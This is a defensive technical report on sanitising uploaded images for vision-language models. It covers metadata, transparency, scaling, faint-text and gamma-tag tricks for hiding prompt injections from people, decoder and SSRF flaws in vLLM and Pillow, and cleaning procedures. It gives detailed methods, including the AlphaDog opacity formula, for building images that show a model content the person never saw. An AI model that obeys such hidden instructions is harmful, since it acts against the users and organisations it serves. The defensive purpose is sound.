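# Sanitising uploaded images before an AI model reads them

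## How an uploaded image reaches a model, and where content can hide in it

Image sanitisation means checking and cleaning an image file after someone uploads it and before an AI model processes it. It is meant to stop content that the person who uploaded or approved the image never saw from reaching the model or software connected to it. Such content became a serious problem once models could read text in images and companies had connected those models to email, calendars and file systems.

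This report covers vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text or tool calls. A tool call is a structured request for other software to act, for instance by sending an email. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model outputs the name of a tool and its arguments, other software runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation.

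In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material a model processes, aiming to override what the user asked for. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C attributes the weakness to the way a language model predicts the next token (a small unit of text) from everything that came before, with nothing inside the model to separate commands from data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, the comparable attack on databases, by sending the query and the data separately, but language models have no equivalent separation. Images give attackers another place to put instructions, and OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, warns specifically about instructions hidden in them.

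### From file to tool call

Suppose an employee photographs a restaurant receipt and uploads it to a company's AI assistant that can file expense claims and send email. The phone saves the photo as a JPEG file of 2,000 by 1,500 pixels and sends it to the server as a string of bytes. Most of those bytes are compressed picture data. The rest include metadata, which is information stored alongside the pixels, such as camera details, captions, location and a tag for the picture's orientation.

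A decoder unpacks the bytes into a pixel array. The receipt becomes 1,500 rows of 2,000 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, which makes nine million numbers. Decoding already involves choices. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude accepts animated formats but uses only the first frame, and Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* mentions format conversion and orientation correction among the steps that follow an upload.

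The next step is resampling, which computes a new pixel grid from the old one. Models have different limits on image size. Anthropic's standard tier shrinks the receipt to 1,269 by 952 pixels, about 40% of its original pixel count, while models on the high-resolution tier take it at full size. OpenAI's developer guide gives GPT-6 Astra a "low" setting, which would shrink the receipt to fit within a 512-by-512-pixel square, and a default setting, which would leave its size unchanged. Google's *Media resolution* instead limits the number of tokens per image, to 1,120 at the level Google recommends for most pictures. The same receipt can therefore reach different models as different images, and the employee usually doesn't know which version a model receives.

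The software next cuts the grid into patches. Claude's are 28 pixels square. With blank padding added at the right and bottom edges where needed, the shrunken receipt comes to 46 by 34 patches, or 1,564 in all. OpenAI's newer models use patches 32 pixels square.

A model that reads images usually has the three parts listed in *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026): a vision encoder that turns the image into a sequence of numerical vectors, a projector that converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model itself. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Google's open model Gemma 3. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 4,096 patches, which are averaged into 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. These tokens enter the prompt alongside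 the user's text. Because the same language model processes both the print on the receipt and the employee's typed request, an instruction in a picture can compete with one from the user.

Finally, the model emits a tool call, perhaps to file a claim for the total, and the expense software carries it out. That software may also open the original file, including its metadata, so the model and the software may receive different content from the same upload.

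### Two views of one file

Hidden content is anything in an image file that reaches the model or a tool but that the responsible person does not see. *Through Human Eyes and Machine Eyes* (Xiu, 2026) describes this difference using two sets, for headsets that send screenshots to an AI model. S is what the system captures, and H is what the wearer can see. The overlap S ∩ H reaches both, S \ H (in S but outside H) reaches only the system, and H \ S reaches only the wearer. On a Meta Quest 3, the screenshot was a rectangle while the visible field was roughly an ellipse, at least for Xiu, the only observer, so text in a corner could reach the model unseen. For uploads, S is whatever the model or tool receives, H is whatever the interface showed the person, and hidden content is S \ H.

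Problems can also arise when a person can see content that the model cannot. In *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) put two photographs of rhinoceroses on a disk image, with a note claiming they showed triceratopses. The software connecting the model to the disk image passed files only as text, so the model could read the note but not see the photographs. It reported that there were no rhino pictures. Breitinger and colleagues call any such difference between tools, people and models a "perception gap".

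Content can also be hidden in formats other than images. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) describes PDFs whose extracted text differs from the page on screen. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines approval windows that fail to display characters the model receives. It treats this as an instance of a general failure, in which a defence inspects one representation of the data and the recipient processes another. An image checker can fail in the same way if it examines the original upload but the model receives a resized copy.

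Three related problems are distinct from hidden content. One is a visible instruction that nobody notices. If the receipt has a line in ordinary print telling software to approve the total, and the employee doesn't read it, the line still isn't hidden, because it appears in both the image the employee sees and the image the model receives.

An adversarial perturbation is a set of small pixel changes computed to alter a model's output. One way to distinguish it from hidden text or a hidden picture is to show a person the exact pixels the model received, with enlargement and extra contrast if necessary. Hidden text or a hidden picture becomes visible, but a perturbation generally still looks like noise because it holds no message for a person to read. Breitinger and colleagues also separate perturbations from injections, because with a perturbation the classifier runs normally and merely reaches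 a wrong result. The two categories can overlap, however. *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection* (2023) demonstrated perturbations that made two open-source models follow an attacker's instruction while still answering questions about the picture correctly. The effect is prompt injection, but previewing the image would not expose it.

Lastly, ordinary malware attacks the software that handles the file. Malformed bytes might trigger a decoder bug that lets an attacker's code run before any model is involved. The same upload could also carry hidden text, which fixing the decoder would not remove.

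### Three hiding places

An image file can also hold content outside the main picture, such as captions and other metadata, later frames of an animation, or extra bytes after the end of the picture. Anthropic states that Claude receives no metadata from images, and OpenAI states that its models do not process metadata or original file names. A caption in the receipt photo's metadata would therefore not reach either company's model through the image input. It would reach a tool that opens the original file, and the model would then receive it if the tool copied it into its answer.

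Other content lies in pixels that change meaning when software processes them. Transparency is the easiest case to follow. PNG and WebP files can store an opacity value A for each pixel, from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (opaque), and an image viewer blends the pixel with the background:

seen = A × stored + (1 − A) × background

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel with stored value 0 and opacity 0.5 looks mid-grey on a white page, but software that discards the opacity reads it as black. Xia and Chen (2025) used this difference in *AlphaDog* to build files that show one picture to a person and another to a model. They chose both pictures, then calculated the opacity each pixel needed. Because one opacity value applies to all three colours, the method works only for grey images or grey regions, but that includes most receipts. Of the 100 image-recognition systems they examined,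 98 discarded the opacity channel. Those systems are now old, so the count is weak evidence about current products, but the arithmetic applies to any pipeline that still drops the channel.

Shrinking an image can have a similar effect. The security firm Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* showed this in 2025 with pictures whose instructions appeared only after Google's Gemini products had downscaled them. A person and a model can also see different versions of an image when no attacker is involved. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that, in its pilot experiments, the loading software ignored an orientation tag on 28 of the 100 images. A viewer that respects the tag would have displayed those pictures the right way up, while the experiment ran on turned or mirrored ones.

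Finally, the picture itself can contain text that is readable but faint, small or easy to ignore. The programmer Simon Willison recorded an early example from 2023, in which GPT-4 obeyed off-white writing on a square that looked blank. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* describes an attack on an AI browser that used faint light blue text on yellow. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, automated the choice of colour with a program that makes each letter slightly brighter than the average background behind it, for example (57, 56, 59) on (37, 36, 39), on a scale that runs to 255. The gap between what models and people can read may widen as models improve, since some developers want models that read what people can't. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a model trained to read illegible text. Text in the picture ranges from lettering too faint to make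 out on the employee's screen, which is hidden, to small print that anyone could read, which is merely unnoticed, and the model may obey both.

### Hard cases

A QR code is visible, but people cannot read the web address in it by eye. Breitinger and colleagues call content "hidden" if a reader handles it but cannot judge it without further help, and "unreachable" if the reader cannot examine it at all. For a person, the address is hidden until a phone camera decodes it. It counts as hidden content if the model or a tool also decodes the code; otherwise, the code is only a pattern of squares to the system.

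An invisible watermark is a signal worked into the pixels to mark where a picture came from. Its message reaches no one unless some component detects it. When a tool does detect it, the tool receives something the person did not see, so the watermark fits the definition of hidden content even though it is harmless and probably wanted. That seems right, because the definition depends on whether the person can see the content, whatever its purpose. A cleaning step that removes hidden content therefore can't be expected to keep the useful kind.

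The definition of hidden content needs a responsible person because one person may know about content that another can't see. For example, an employee might type "lunch with client" into the caption in a photo's metadata, and a manager might approve the expense claim from a preview that doesn't show the caption. If the expense tool reads the caption, the caption is hidden content for the manager but not for the employee.

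Ordinary visible text in an image can also read as an instruction. Suppose the receipt photo includes a notice on the counter reading "Email us your booking details." The notice is in plain view and nobody aimed it at a model, so it is neither hidden content nor prompt injection, but a model might still follow it. If someone had put up the same notice to steer AI assistants, it would be prompt injection. The pixels would be identical in both cases, so image cleaning cannot determine the intention behind the notice.

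The most awkward case is a large image that the user saw only as a thumbnail. The user could have opened it and read its text at full size. But they approved it based on the thumbnail, where the text was unreadable, so the text counts as hidden. This reading places responsibility on the interface, which a designer can change.

### Who uploaded it

Sometimes the uploader is the attacker. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. An employee could doctor a receipt in the same way. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes a stranger who posts an image in a public chat channel connected to someone else's AI agent. The agent then overwrites a file on its owner's server. Showing the uploader a preview or asking them for confirmation is useless in these cases, because the people who need protecting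 are the recruiter, the employer and the agent's owner. The checks have to run where the uploader cannot switch them off.

In the other situation, the uploader is the victim, passing on someone else's image. The employee forwards a receipt that a supplier sent by email, without knowing that the supplier tampered with it. Chen and colleagues base their main threat model on this situation, in which the user's request is trustworthy but the picture is not. Here the uploader can help by spotting a changed picture in an accurate preview, or by refusing to confirm an email they never meant to send. A service often cannot tell which situation it faces, so it can benefit from the uploader's vigilance but shouldn't depend on it.

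Defenders can intervene at each stage of the receipt's processing. File validation checks an upload's format, size and structure before and during decoding. Re-encoding decodes the image to pixels and writes a new file from them, to remove any other data the original file contained. Lossy re-encoding also discards fine detail, which may disrupt content that depends on exact pixel values. Resizing rules determine whether the system rejects or shrinks an oversized image, how it shrinks it, and what the user sees of the result. Text screening uses optical character recognition (OCR) to extract words from the image, then checks them for instructions. Limits on tool calls restrict what the model can make other software do if an instruction gets through.

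## Checking the file before and during decoding

Input validation accepts or refuses a file but, unlike cleaning, does not change it. A receipt photo that passes validation is still exactly as the phone saved it, including its caption and any faint text in the picture, so validation does very little against hidden content. It protects the software that opens the file and ensures that the cleaning steps receive a kind of file they can handle.

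The checks that take the least computation come first. A server can count a file's bytes without interpreting them, identify the file type from its first few bytes, and read the image's dimensions from a short header. Decoding is the dangerous step, and the server doesn't need to do it until these checks are done.

### Size and type

A byte limit works only if the server applies it while the data is still arriving. vLLM, a popular open-source program for running AI models on servers, stops downloading a media file once it exceeds the limit, which is 256 MB by default, according to vLLM's *Security*. For speech uploads, however, vLLM documented a 25 MB limit but checked it only after reading the whole file, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package*. An attacker could therefore fill the server's memory with an oversized file. A receipt photo takes up a few megabytes, so an expense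 assistant can set its limit far below 256 MB and reject few files other than long scans and uncompressed pictures.

The file type appears in up to three places: the ending of the file name, a Content-Type label that the sender's software attaches, and a signature in the file's opening bytes. The sender can easily forge the name and the label. OWASP's *File Upload Cheat Sheet* gives the example of a double ending, .jpg.php, which passes a check that only looks for ".jpg" somewhere in the name, even though a web server may run the file as a program.

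The signature is a better guide because decoding software often relies on it too. Pillow, Python's most common image library, ignores the file name and chooses a decoder from the content. Pillow's *Security* warns that a file called safe.png may contain TIFF, JPEG 2000 or EPS data and cause a riskier decoder to run. EPS is the riskiest of these because Pillow passes it to Ghostscript, a separate program with a long history of flaws that let attackers run their own code. A wrong name isn't proof of an attack, since people rename files. Refusing every mismatch will annoy some of them, so a service can instead ignore the name and use the type it detected.

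A service with an allow-list accepts only the formats on that list. Pillow contains more than 40 format parsers, but a service that handles photos needs perhaps three, and a setting in Pillow restricts which ones it tries. OWASP strongly advises against using a list of forbidden types instead. Any format missing from that list would get through.

Allow-lists reject some ordinary users' files. iPhones save photos as HEIC by default, so a service that takes only JPEG and PNG refuses them. Its app can convert the photos on the phone, or its server can accept HEIC, which adds another complicated decoder. TIFF is common in scanning and archiving. A TIFF file can hold many pages linked by a chain of internal directories, which Pillow's documentation lists among the structures that can exhaust processor time or memory before any pixels are decoded. A chat assistant can reasonably refuse TIFF, but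 a law firm's document system probably has to accept it.

### SVG and files in two formats

An SVG file is a text document, but developers often add SVG to the allow-list because it looks like any other image format. The file stores instructions such as "draw a red rectangle 300 units wide" rather than compressed pixels like a JPEG, and it can also contain ordinary text, links and scripts. OnSecurity's *File upload tricks and checklist* shows an SVG file that draws a rectangle and also contains a script. If a website displays such an upload as a page of its own, the script can run in a visitor's browser with that site's privileges.

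SVG files also cause trouble for a model because they have no pixels until a program draws them. Programs may differ in the fonts they have and the linked pictures they load, so the employee and the model can get different images. Text placed outside the drawing area appears in neither image, but a tool that opens the file as text will read it. The simplest policy is to refuse SVG. A service that needs logos or diagrams can draw the file in an isolated process without network access and treat the resulting pixels as the upload.

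Some files are valid in two formats at once. A JPEG decoder starts at the beginning of a file and stops at the end-of-image marker, while a ZIP reader starts at the end of the file, where the archive's table of contents is stored. Someone can therefore append a ZIP archive to a receipt photo to make a file that opens correctly as either. Because the file is a valid JPEG named receipt.jpg, it passes checks on both its name and its signature. The harm comes later, if another program independently identifies the file as an archive and unpacks it.

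A stricter check parses the file to the end of its image structure and rejects it if any bytes are left over. But some phones append a short video clip to a JPEG, so this check would reject genuine photos. Re-encoding the image, which drops the extra bytes, usually works better. Whichever method a service uses, it should pass the detected type along with the file so that later programs don't have to infer the type themselves.

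### Dimensions and frames

Suppose an uploaded file's header declares an image of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels. Decoded at four bytes a pixel (red, green, blue and opacity), it needs

20,000 × 20,000 × 4 = 1,600,000,000 bytes

or 1.6 GB, however small the file. An image in one flat colour compresses to almost nothing. Bun's *Image.ConstructorOptions.maxPixels*, part of the manual for a JavaScript system, mentions a 32 KiB PNG that decodes to 1 GiB. At the same ratio, the 1.6 GB image would fit in a file of about 49 kB. Ten such uploads at once would take 16 GB of memory and could bring down a server. Security engineers call such a file a decompression bomb.

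The defence is to read the width and height from the header, multiply them, and refuse the file if the product is too large, before reserving any memory for pixels. Pillow's *Image module* gives a default limit of 89,478,485 pixels, which is a quarter of a gigabyte at three bytes each. Pillow issues a warning but carries on above that limit, and stops with an error above twice the limit, or 178,956,970 pixels.

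| Image | Pixels | Memory at 4 bytes a pixel | Pillow's default response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 × 1,500 (the receipt) | 3 million | 12 MB | opens it |
| 9,000 × 9,000 | 81 million | 324 MB | opens it |
| 13,000 × 13,000 | 169 million | 676 MB | warns, then opens it |
| 20,000 × 20,000 | 400 million | 1.6 GB | refuses it |

An image large enough to trigger Pillow's warning but not its refusal can still cause problems for a busy server, and Pillow recommends treating the warning as an error. vLLM uses the higher of the two limits as its default, which allows an image with about 60 times as many pixels as the receipt. Both defaults are higher than a service that expects phone photos needs. A lower limit has little downside for such a service and also helps against pictures that change when software shrinks them.

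Pixel limits can fail in several ways. In an old test at Wikimedia, an engineer sent a bomb of 50.6 billion pixels to an image-resizing service whose width and height limits applied only to the resized output. The service tried to open the original and crashed. A decoder can also lack the check. Pillow's *12.2.0 (2026-04-01)* (2026) reports that the library had been decompressing data from FITS files, a format astronomers use, without any limit. Pillow's *12.3.0 (2026-07-01)* (2026) reports adding missing checks for GD images and fonts. Few photo services need any of these formats, which is another reason to keep the allow-list short. The number of pixels also doesn't fully determine memory use. According to Bun, a PNG that consists of one very wide row can need up to 20 bytes a pixel during decoding.

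There should also be a minimum for image dimensions, since few users would need to upload very tiny images. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22773* describes a 1×1-pixel image that could shut down an entire vLLM server running a model with the Idefics3 vision component.

Upper limits can block harmless files. In 2018 a user of img2pdf, a program that turns images into PDFs, tried to convert a scanned ethnic map of European Russia from 1875. The map was harmless, but its size set off Pillow's bomb check, and the user got a zero-byte PDF (img2pdf, 2018). A service that refuses such a file should explain why and invite the user to upload a cropped section, because shrinking the whole map might make the place names unreadable.

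An animation can get past a pixel limit by spreading its pixels over many frames. A thousand frames of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels are each small, but they need 4 GB of memory if the decoder keeps them all. vLLM had a default limit of 32 frames, but didn't apply it to JPEG images sent as a comma-separated string. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-34755* explains that one request with thousands of images could exhaust the server's memory and crash it.

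Refusing every file with more than one frame blocks animated GIFs and stickers. If the model uses only the first frame, as Claude does, the service could instead clean the file by keeping only that frame. But if the user uploaded a screen recording and the important part comes later, a clear refusal is better than an answer based only on the first frame.

### Decoding in isolation

After these checks, the decoder still has to process data that an attacker may have written. Most decoders are in C or C++, where a miscalculated length can make a program write past the memory it reserved. An attacker who controls what gets written there can sometimes make the program run the attacker's code.

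The best-known recent example is the 2023 flaw in libwebp, the library that many browsers and apps use to decode WebP images. Apple's security team and the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported the flaw on September 6, and Google announced a fix for Chrome on September 11, in a notice that Openwall (2023) reproduces. Attackers were already using it. OSV's *CVE-2023-4863* (2023) describes a write outside the reserved memory. In *The WebP 0day*, Isosceles traces the flaw to the code that builds the decoder's decompression tables, and judges that it was probably one of the bugs used in BLASTPASS, an attack on iPhones. An allow-list would not have protected a service that accepts WebP, since a malicious file can have the right name and signature and modest dimensions.

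In February 2026, *Pillow 12.1.1 released with fix for CVE-2026-25990* (Coopersmith, 2026) reported that opening a specially crafted PSD (Adobe Photoshop) file could make Pillow write outside its memory. The fix overlooked a case in which a calculation exceeds the largest number the computer can store, and Pillow's developers had to correct it in April. A service that told Pillow to open only JPEG and PNG files would not have run the faulty PSD code, either before the first fix or between the two.

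The most serious recent case for AI systems, made public on February 2, 2026, combined two flaws. When someone sent vLLM an invalid image, it returned Pillow's error message, which included a memory address. Operating systems place programs at random addresses so that attackers have to guess them. According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the leaked address cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight. The attacker could then exploit an overflow in a JPEG 2000 decoder to run commands on the server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that a link to a malicious video was enough if the server ran a video model, and that a default installation required no login. Version 0.14.1 fixed it, but GitLab later recorded that addresses still leaked through vLLM's Anthropic-compatible interface.

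Isolation limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. The server starts a separate process to decode the file's bytes and denies it access to the network and other files. The operating system stops the process if it exceeds a fixed limit on memory or processor time. The process returns either pixels or a failure, and the main program checks that the pixels have the expected dimensions. If decoding fails, the user should see "could not read this image", never the decoder's own error message. In the vLLM case, showing only that message would have hidden the memory address, and isolation would have confined the attacker's commands to a process with no valuable data.

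Isolation comes first in Pillow's list of recommendations, ahead of pixel limits and allow-lists. That order seems right, because the other checks cover only dangers that somebody anticipated. Isolation makes a service slower and harder to run, and a strict time limit will occasionally reject a large but genuine image.

Another approach is to write the checking code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which prevents a program from writing outside its reserved memory. Meta (2026) has done this for WhatsApp, which more than three billion people use. The work began after Stagefright, a 2015 flaw in Android's media software that WhatsApp could not repair. WhatsApp adapted its existing C++ library for MP4 videos to detect files that broke the format's rules and might trigger the flaw on the recipient's phone. Because the library automatically examined files from strangers, attackers could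 target it too, so the company replaced its 160,000 lines of C++ with 90,000 lines of Rust and ran both versions on the same inputs to find differences.

WhatsApp's checks now also detect files disguised as another type and PDFs that contain scripts or other files. Meta acknowledges that format checks won't stop every attack, and it doesn't report how many they have stopped. Its account shows that memory-safe checking is practical on billions of devices, but gives less evidence of how much safer users are. A well-formed file can still exploit a later decoder, so a service that adopts such checks also needs isolation.

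### Images fetched from a URL

Many AI services also accept a web address and download the image themselves. This adds a risk that uploads don't have, because the server may be able to reach machines that the user can't. Someone could submit an address inside the company's network, or 169.254.169.254, where cloud providers give a server information about itself, sometimes including passwords. This attack is called server-side request forgery. The vLLM project recommends listing the domains from which the server may fetch media. It also suggests turning off redirects, since a permitted site could otherwise send the server to a forbidden one.

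Checking an address correctly is hard. In October 2025, OSV's *GHSA-3f6c-7fw2-ppm4* recorded that users could make vLLM contact internal addresses. In January 2026, OSV's *CVE-2026-24779* recorded the same kind of flaw. By then vLLM restricted which hosts it would contact, but it interpreted each address with two pieces of software that treated backslashes differently, so an address could pass the check as one host and lead the server to another. According to NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-0597*, the fix had a similar mismatch between the software that checked the address and the software that downloaded the file. GitLab also lists an image loader for one family of models that skipped the checks entirely.

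Relying on the address check alone would be unwise after so many failed repairs. The downloader should run on a machine or in a process with no route to internal systems, so that a misread address can't lead to them. It should also apply the byte limit as data arrives, because the server may be slow or never stop sending.

The content at an address can also change between requests. The attacker's server might send a harmless receipt to the checking software, a different picture to the model's software a second later, and a third to the employee's browser for the preview. To prevent this, the service should download the image once, check those bytes, and make both the preview and the model's copy from them. It should not pass the address to anything that might fetch the image again.

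A list of permitted domains is the most restrictive rule here, since it excludes most of the web. That is acceptable for an expense assistant, whose receipts mostly arrive as uploads, but not for an assistant that describes any picture a user finds online. Such a service has to accept unknown domains and rely on the isolated downloader.

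## Rebuilding the file from its pixels

Once a file passes validation, the service can rebuild it to keep the picture and discard everything else. The service first converts the upload into a canonical image, a single array of pixels with a fixed colour space, orientation and opacity, and then writes a new file from it. The re-encoding is lossless if the new file stores the pixel values exactly, as a PNG does. JPEG takes less space but alters the pixels.

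Many websites use a weaker method and strip the metadata by deleting certain fields from the original file. Transloadit's *What is Image Metadata?* points out that three metadata standards (EXIF, IPTC and XMP) can hold versions of the same caption or date, so deleting one copy may leave the others. Stripping leaves in any field missing from its list, just as a list of forbidden file types lets through any type it omits. A rebuild avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on listing what to remove.

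### The procedure

1. Decode the file once, in the isolated process, and use that result for everything that follows.
2. Keep one frame, normally the first.
3. Read the orientation tag and turn or mirror the pixels to match.
4. Convert the colours to sRGB, the standard colour space of the web, with 8 bits each for red, green and blue. Keep any opacity values for now.
5. Blend the picture with a stated background colour, usually white, and drop the opacity values.
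6. Copy the red, green and blue values into a new, empty image.
7. Write that image to a new file, and make both the model's copy and the user's preview from it.

Copying the pixel values into an empty image leaves behind the tags that image libraries often attach to the picture in memory when they open a file. Some libraries would otherwise write those tags into the next file they save. A full-colour PNG needs only a header, pixel data and an end marker, so the service can check that the new file contains nothing else.

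The order of the steps matters because some destroy information that others need. If the service discards the metadata before reading the orientation tag, a photo taken with the phone on its side stays sideways. If it rotates the pixels but keeps the tag, the next program to open the image may rotate them again. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that their models may misread rotated images. Even browser engines sometimes mishandle the tag. Wyrzykowski (2026), in *copyExternalImageToTexture is not handling EXIF rotations correctly*, reported such a bug in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, and the developers fixed it the same day.

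The service has to blend the image onto a background before it drops the opacity values. GitHub's *Incorrect transparency after converting indexed image to RGB* (2023) describes a case in which Pillow users dropped them first. Once the image was in RGB, they could no longer tell black pixels from transparent pixels whose stored colour was black.

vLLM, the model-serving program, skipped some of these steps until 2026. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3406* (2026) explains that it ignored the orientation tag and mishandled one kind of transparency. A PNG can store an opacity value for every pixel, or it can have a short list, called tRNS, that marks particular colours as transparent. vLLM blended the first kind correctly but lost the second, so a faint or invisible overlay could become solid in the model's copy. GitLab's *GHSA-8jr5-v98p-w75m* (2026) lists versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0 as affected and rates the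 flaw 4.8 out of 10.

vLLM's newer code applies the orientation tag and checks for both kinds of transparency. If applying the tag fails, however, the code ignores the error and carries on with the unturned picture. That may suit a program whose main job is to run models, but a sanitising service should refuse the file, since it can no longer be sure that the person and the model have the same image.

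The code in WordPress VIP's *Strip image metadata on upload* has a similar weakness. If the stripping request fails, the site keeps the original file, including its metadata, to avoid blocking the upload.

### Metadata text

A model that receives no image metadata can still get a photo's caption if a tool returns it or a developer pastes it into the prompt.

The closest documented attacks used text stored beside an image, not inside its file. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, attacked assistants that answer questions by fetching pictures from a collection. Such an assistant turns the question, each picture and each caption into numerical vectors, then scores each picture:

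score = α × (question · picture) + (1 − α) × (question · caption)

The dots measure similarity, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the picture counts relative to the caption. The attacker couldn't change the picture, so Edemacu and Shokri had a language model write many false captions. They discarded captions that matched the picture too poorly to pass a consistency check. Of the rest, they planted the one closest to the question. The assistants repeated the planted falsehood in up to 91% of cases on one set of questions and 66% on another. Rewording the questions and checking captions against pictures helped little.

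The two models that wrote the answers, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, are old, and the captions contained misinformation rather than instructions to use a tool. Rebuilding the image files would not have helped, because the captions were in a database.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found injected instructions in the metadata of web pages on 61 hosts, often in fields that messaging apps use for link previews. An instruction in a photo's caption field could reach a model in much the same way if software copied the field into a prompt. There is little evidence for that attack, but removing the caption takes so little effort that a service need not wait for more.

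Metadata can also harm the software that reads it. In February 2026 Kaspersky discovered that text in a photo's date field could make ExifTool, a popular metadata program, run an attacker's commands on a Mac under certain settings. ExifTool's developers fixed the flaw that month. Rebuilding an image before any metadata tool opens it would remove such a field.

### Other pictures in the same file

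Cameras often store a thumbnail, which is a complete second picture, in the image's metadata. Some editing programs crop the main picture but leave the old thumbnail, so a file browser may show content that is no longer in the image the model receives. An attacker could create the same mismatch deliberately. Rebuilding the file removes the thumbnail and any archive or video clip stored after the main picture, because none of these is part of the decoded pixels.

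Animations cause a similar problem. The first frame of a GIF can flash past too quickly to read, yet it is the only frame Claude uses. An animated PNG can include a default picture that isn't part of the animation. A browser plays the animation without showing that picture, but software without animation support shows only that picture. If the service chooses one frame and shows the person a preview of it, the person and the model get the same picture. To keep a later GIF frame, the service has to draw the earlier ones first, because GIF frames often store only what changed.

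Many phones now save a gain map with each photo. This is a second image that tells a bright, high-dynamic-range (HDR) screen how much to lighten or darken each area. In simplified form,

shown = base × 2^gain

where the base is the ordinary picture. Suppose the base has letters with a brightness of 0.2 on a background of 0.4, and the gain is 1 on the letters and 0 elsewhere. On an HDR screen the letters also reach 0.4 and vanish, but software that ignores the gain map still receives them. This example follows from the arithmetic and is not a reported attack. The rebuild keeps the base and drops the gain map, so the preview shows the letters.

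### Colour and gamma tags

A pixel's colour depends on both its numbers and the file's colour profile, which specifies, for example, which shade of red the value 255 stands for. iPhones save photos in a wider colour space than sRGB, so software that ignores the profile shows them slightly dull, though this rarely changes what a picture means.

A gamma tag can. PNG files may include a number g that tells viewers how to adjust brightness. For an ordinary screen,

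shown = stored^(1 / (2.2 × g))

The usual value of g is about 0.45, which makes the exponent 1 and leaves the picture unchanged. If someone sets g to 0.02, the exponent is about 22.7. If the picture has letters stored at 0.2 on a background stored at 0.5, software that ignores the tag receives dark letters on mid-grey. An image viewer that applies the tag calculates 0.5^22.7, or about 0.0000001, for the background and an even smaller number for the letters, so the person sees solid black. If the service applies the tag during colour conversion and then rounds to 8 bits, both values become 0 and the letters disappear from the model's copy too.

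The same tag shows why colour conversion comes before blending. A black pixel with opacity 0.5 on a white background should look mid-grey. If the service blends first and applies the tag afterwards, the pixel turns black.

Programs can also read files with 16 bits per colour differently. One may divide the values to fit them into 8 bits, while another treats everything above 255 as white and wipes out most of the picture. The service should convert each file to 8 bits once and give everyone the result.

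### Transparency attacks

Researchers have studied disagreements over transparency more closely than the others. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) hid one grey picture in a PNG's colour values and used the opacity channel to show people a different one. Its sequel, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), found sixteen affected systems. It also added an image that showed people a rising stock chart, while GPT-4 Vision described the falling chart stored underneath.

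*AlphaDog*, the 2025 study by Xia and Chen, gives a formula for such files. For a viewer with a white background, the attacker sets each pixel's opacity to

opacity = (1 − seen) / (1 − stored)

Xia and Chen illustrate it with a tiny image that shows a person the letter K while its colour values spell Z. It needs only four kinds of pixel:

| Stored value (Z) | Value the person sees (K) | Opacity |
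|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Opacity can't exceed 1, so the hidden picture must be at least as dark as the visible one at every pixel. Wherever it is lighter, it shows through. Xia and Chen therefore compressed the hidden picture into the darkest fifth of the brightness range and kept the visible picture brighter than that.

Xia and Chen read the loading code of 80 open-source systems and sent test images to 20 commercial ones. OpenCV, a common image library, drops opacity by default. Pillow and TensorFlow can keep it, but programmers usually discarded it. Only two of Google's products, Bard and the Cloud Vision service, blended images with a background, and Xia and Chen made special files for systems that do this.

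The attack worked every time on systems that accepted the file format. GPT-4 read a 20 mph sign as 75 mph, and Amazon's Rekognition identified a photo of Joe Biden as Barack Obama. A system that drops the opacity channel receives a clear picture chosen by the attacker, which helps explain the perfect success rate.

The evidence that people don't notice is weaker. In a test with 20 participants, all of them identified the intended picture and saw nothing odd. But some image viewers, including Preview on the Mac, use a grey background, which changes how the picture looks. Xia and Chen report that the mean squared error on grey stayed below 0.08, on a scale where black and white differ by 1. An error of 0.08 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.28 per pixel, which an attentive person might well notice.

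Their proposed detector blends each upload with 256 shades of grey and compares the brightness values of each result with those of the stored picture. It flags the file if the two overlap by less than 5% for any shade. It made no mistakes on 1,000 ordinary PNGs and 1,000 attack images. However, it would probably flag a harmless signature drawn in thin black strokes if the transparent pixels around the strokes are also stored as black. Flattening the image onto white is simpler. It gives the model a readable signature and turns an AlphaDog file into the picture that a person sees on a white page.

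Google, Amazon and Microsoft told Xia and Chen that they were working on the problem, and vLLM's developers have since fixed the version of it in their software. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025), by other researchers, extends the attack from images to video.

Software that does flatten images doesn't always use the same background. vLLM's *Multimodal Inputs* gives white as the default, but operators can choose another colour. According to a 2025 forum thread, *RGBA -> RGB default background color vs padding color*, the software for the open model Pixtral used white, while Qwen2-VL's seemed to turn transparent areas black.

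A message can still be hidden from the person approving the image if it matches their viewer's background. Xia and Chen give Preview's background as a grey with value 150. A message in exactly that grey on a transparent image is invisible in Preview, but flattening the image onto white makes it readable to the model. No fixed background can prevent this in every viewer, so the person approving the image needs a preview made from the flattened copy.

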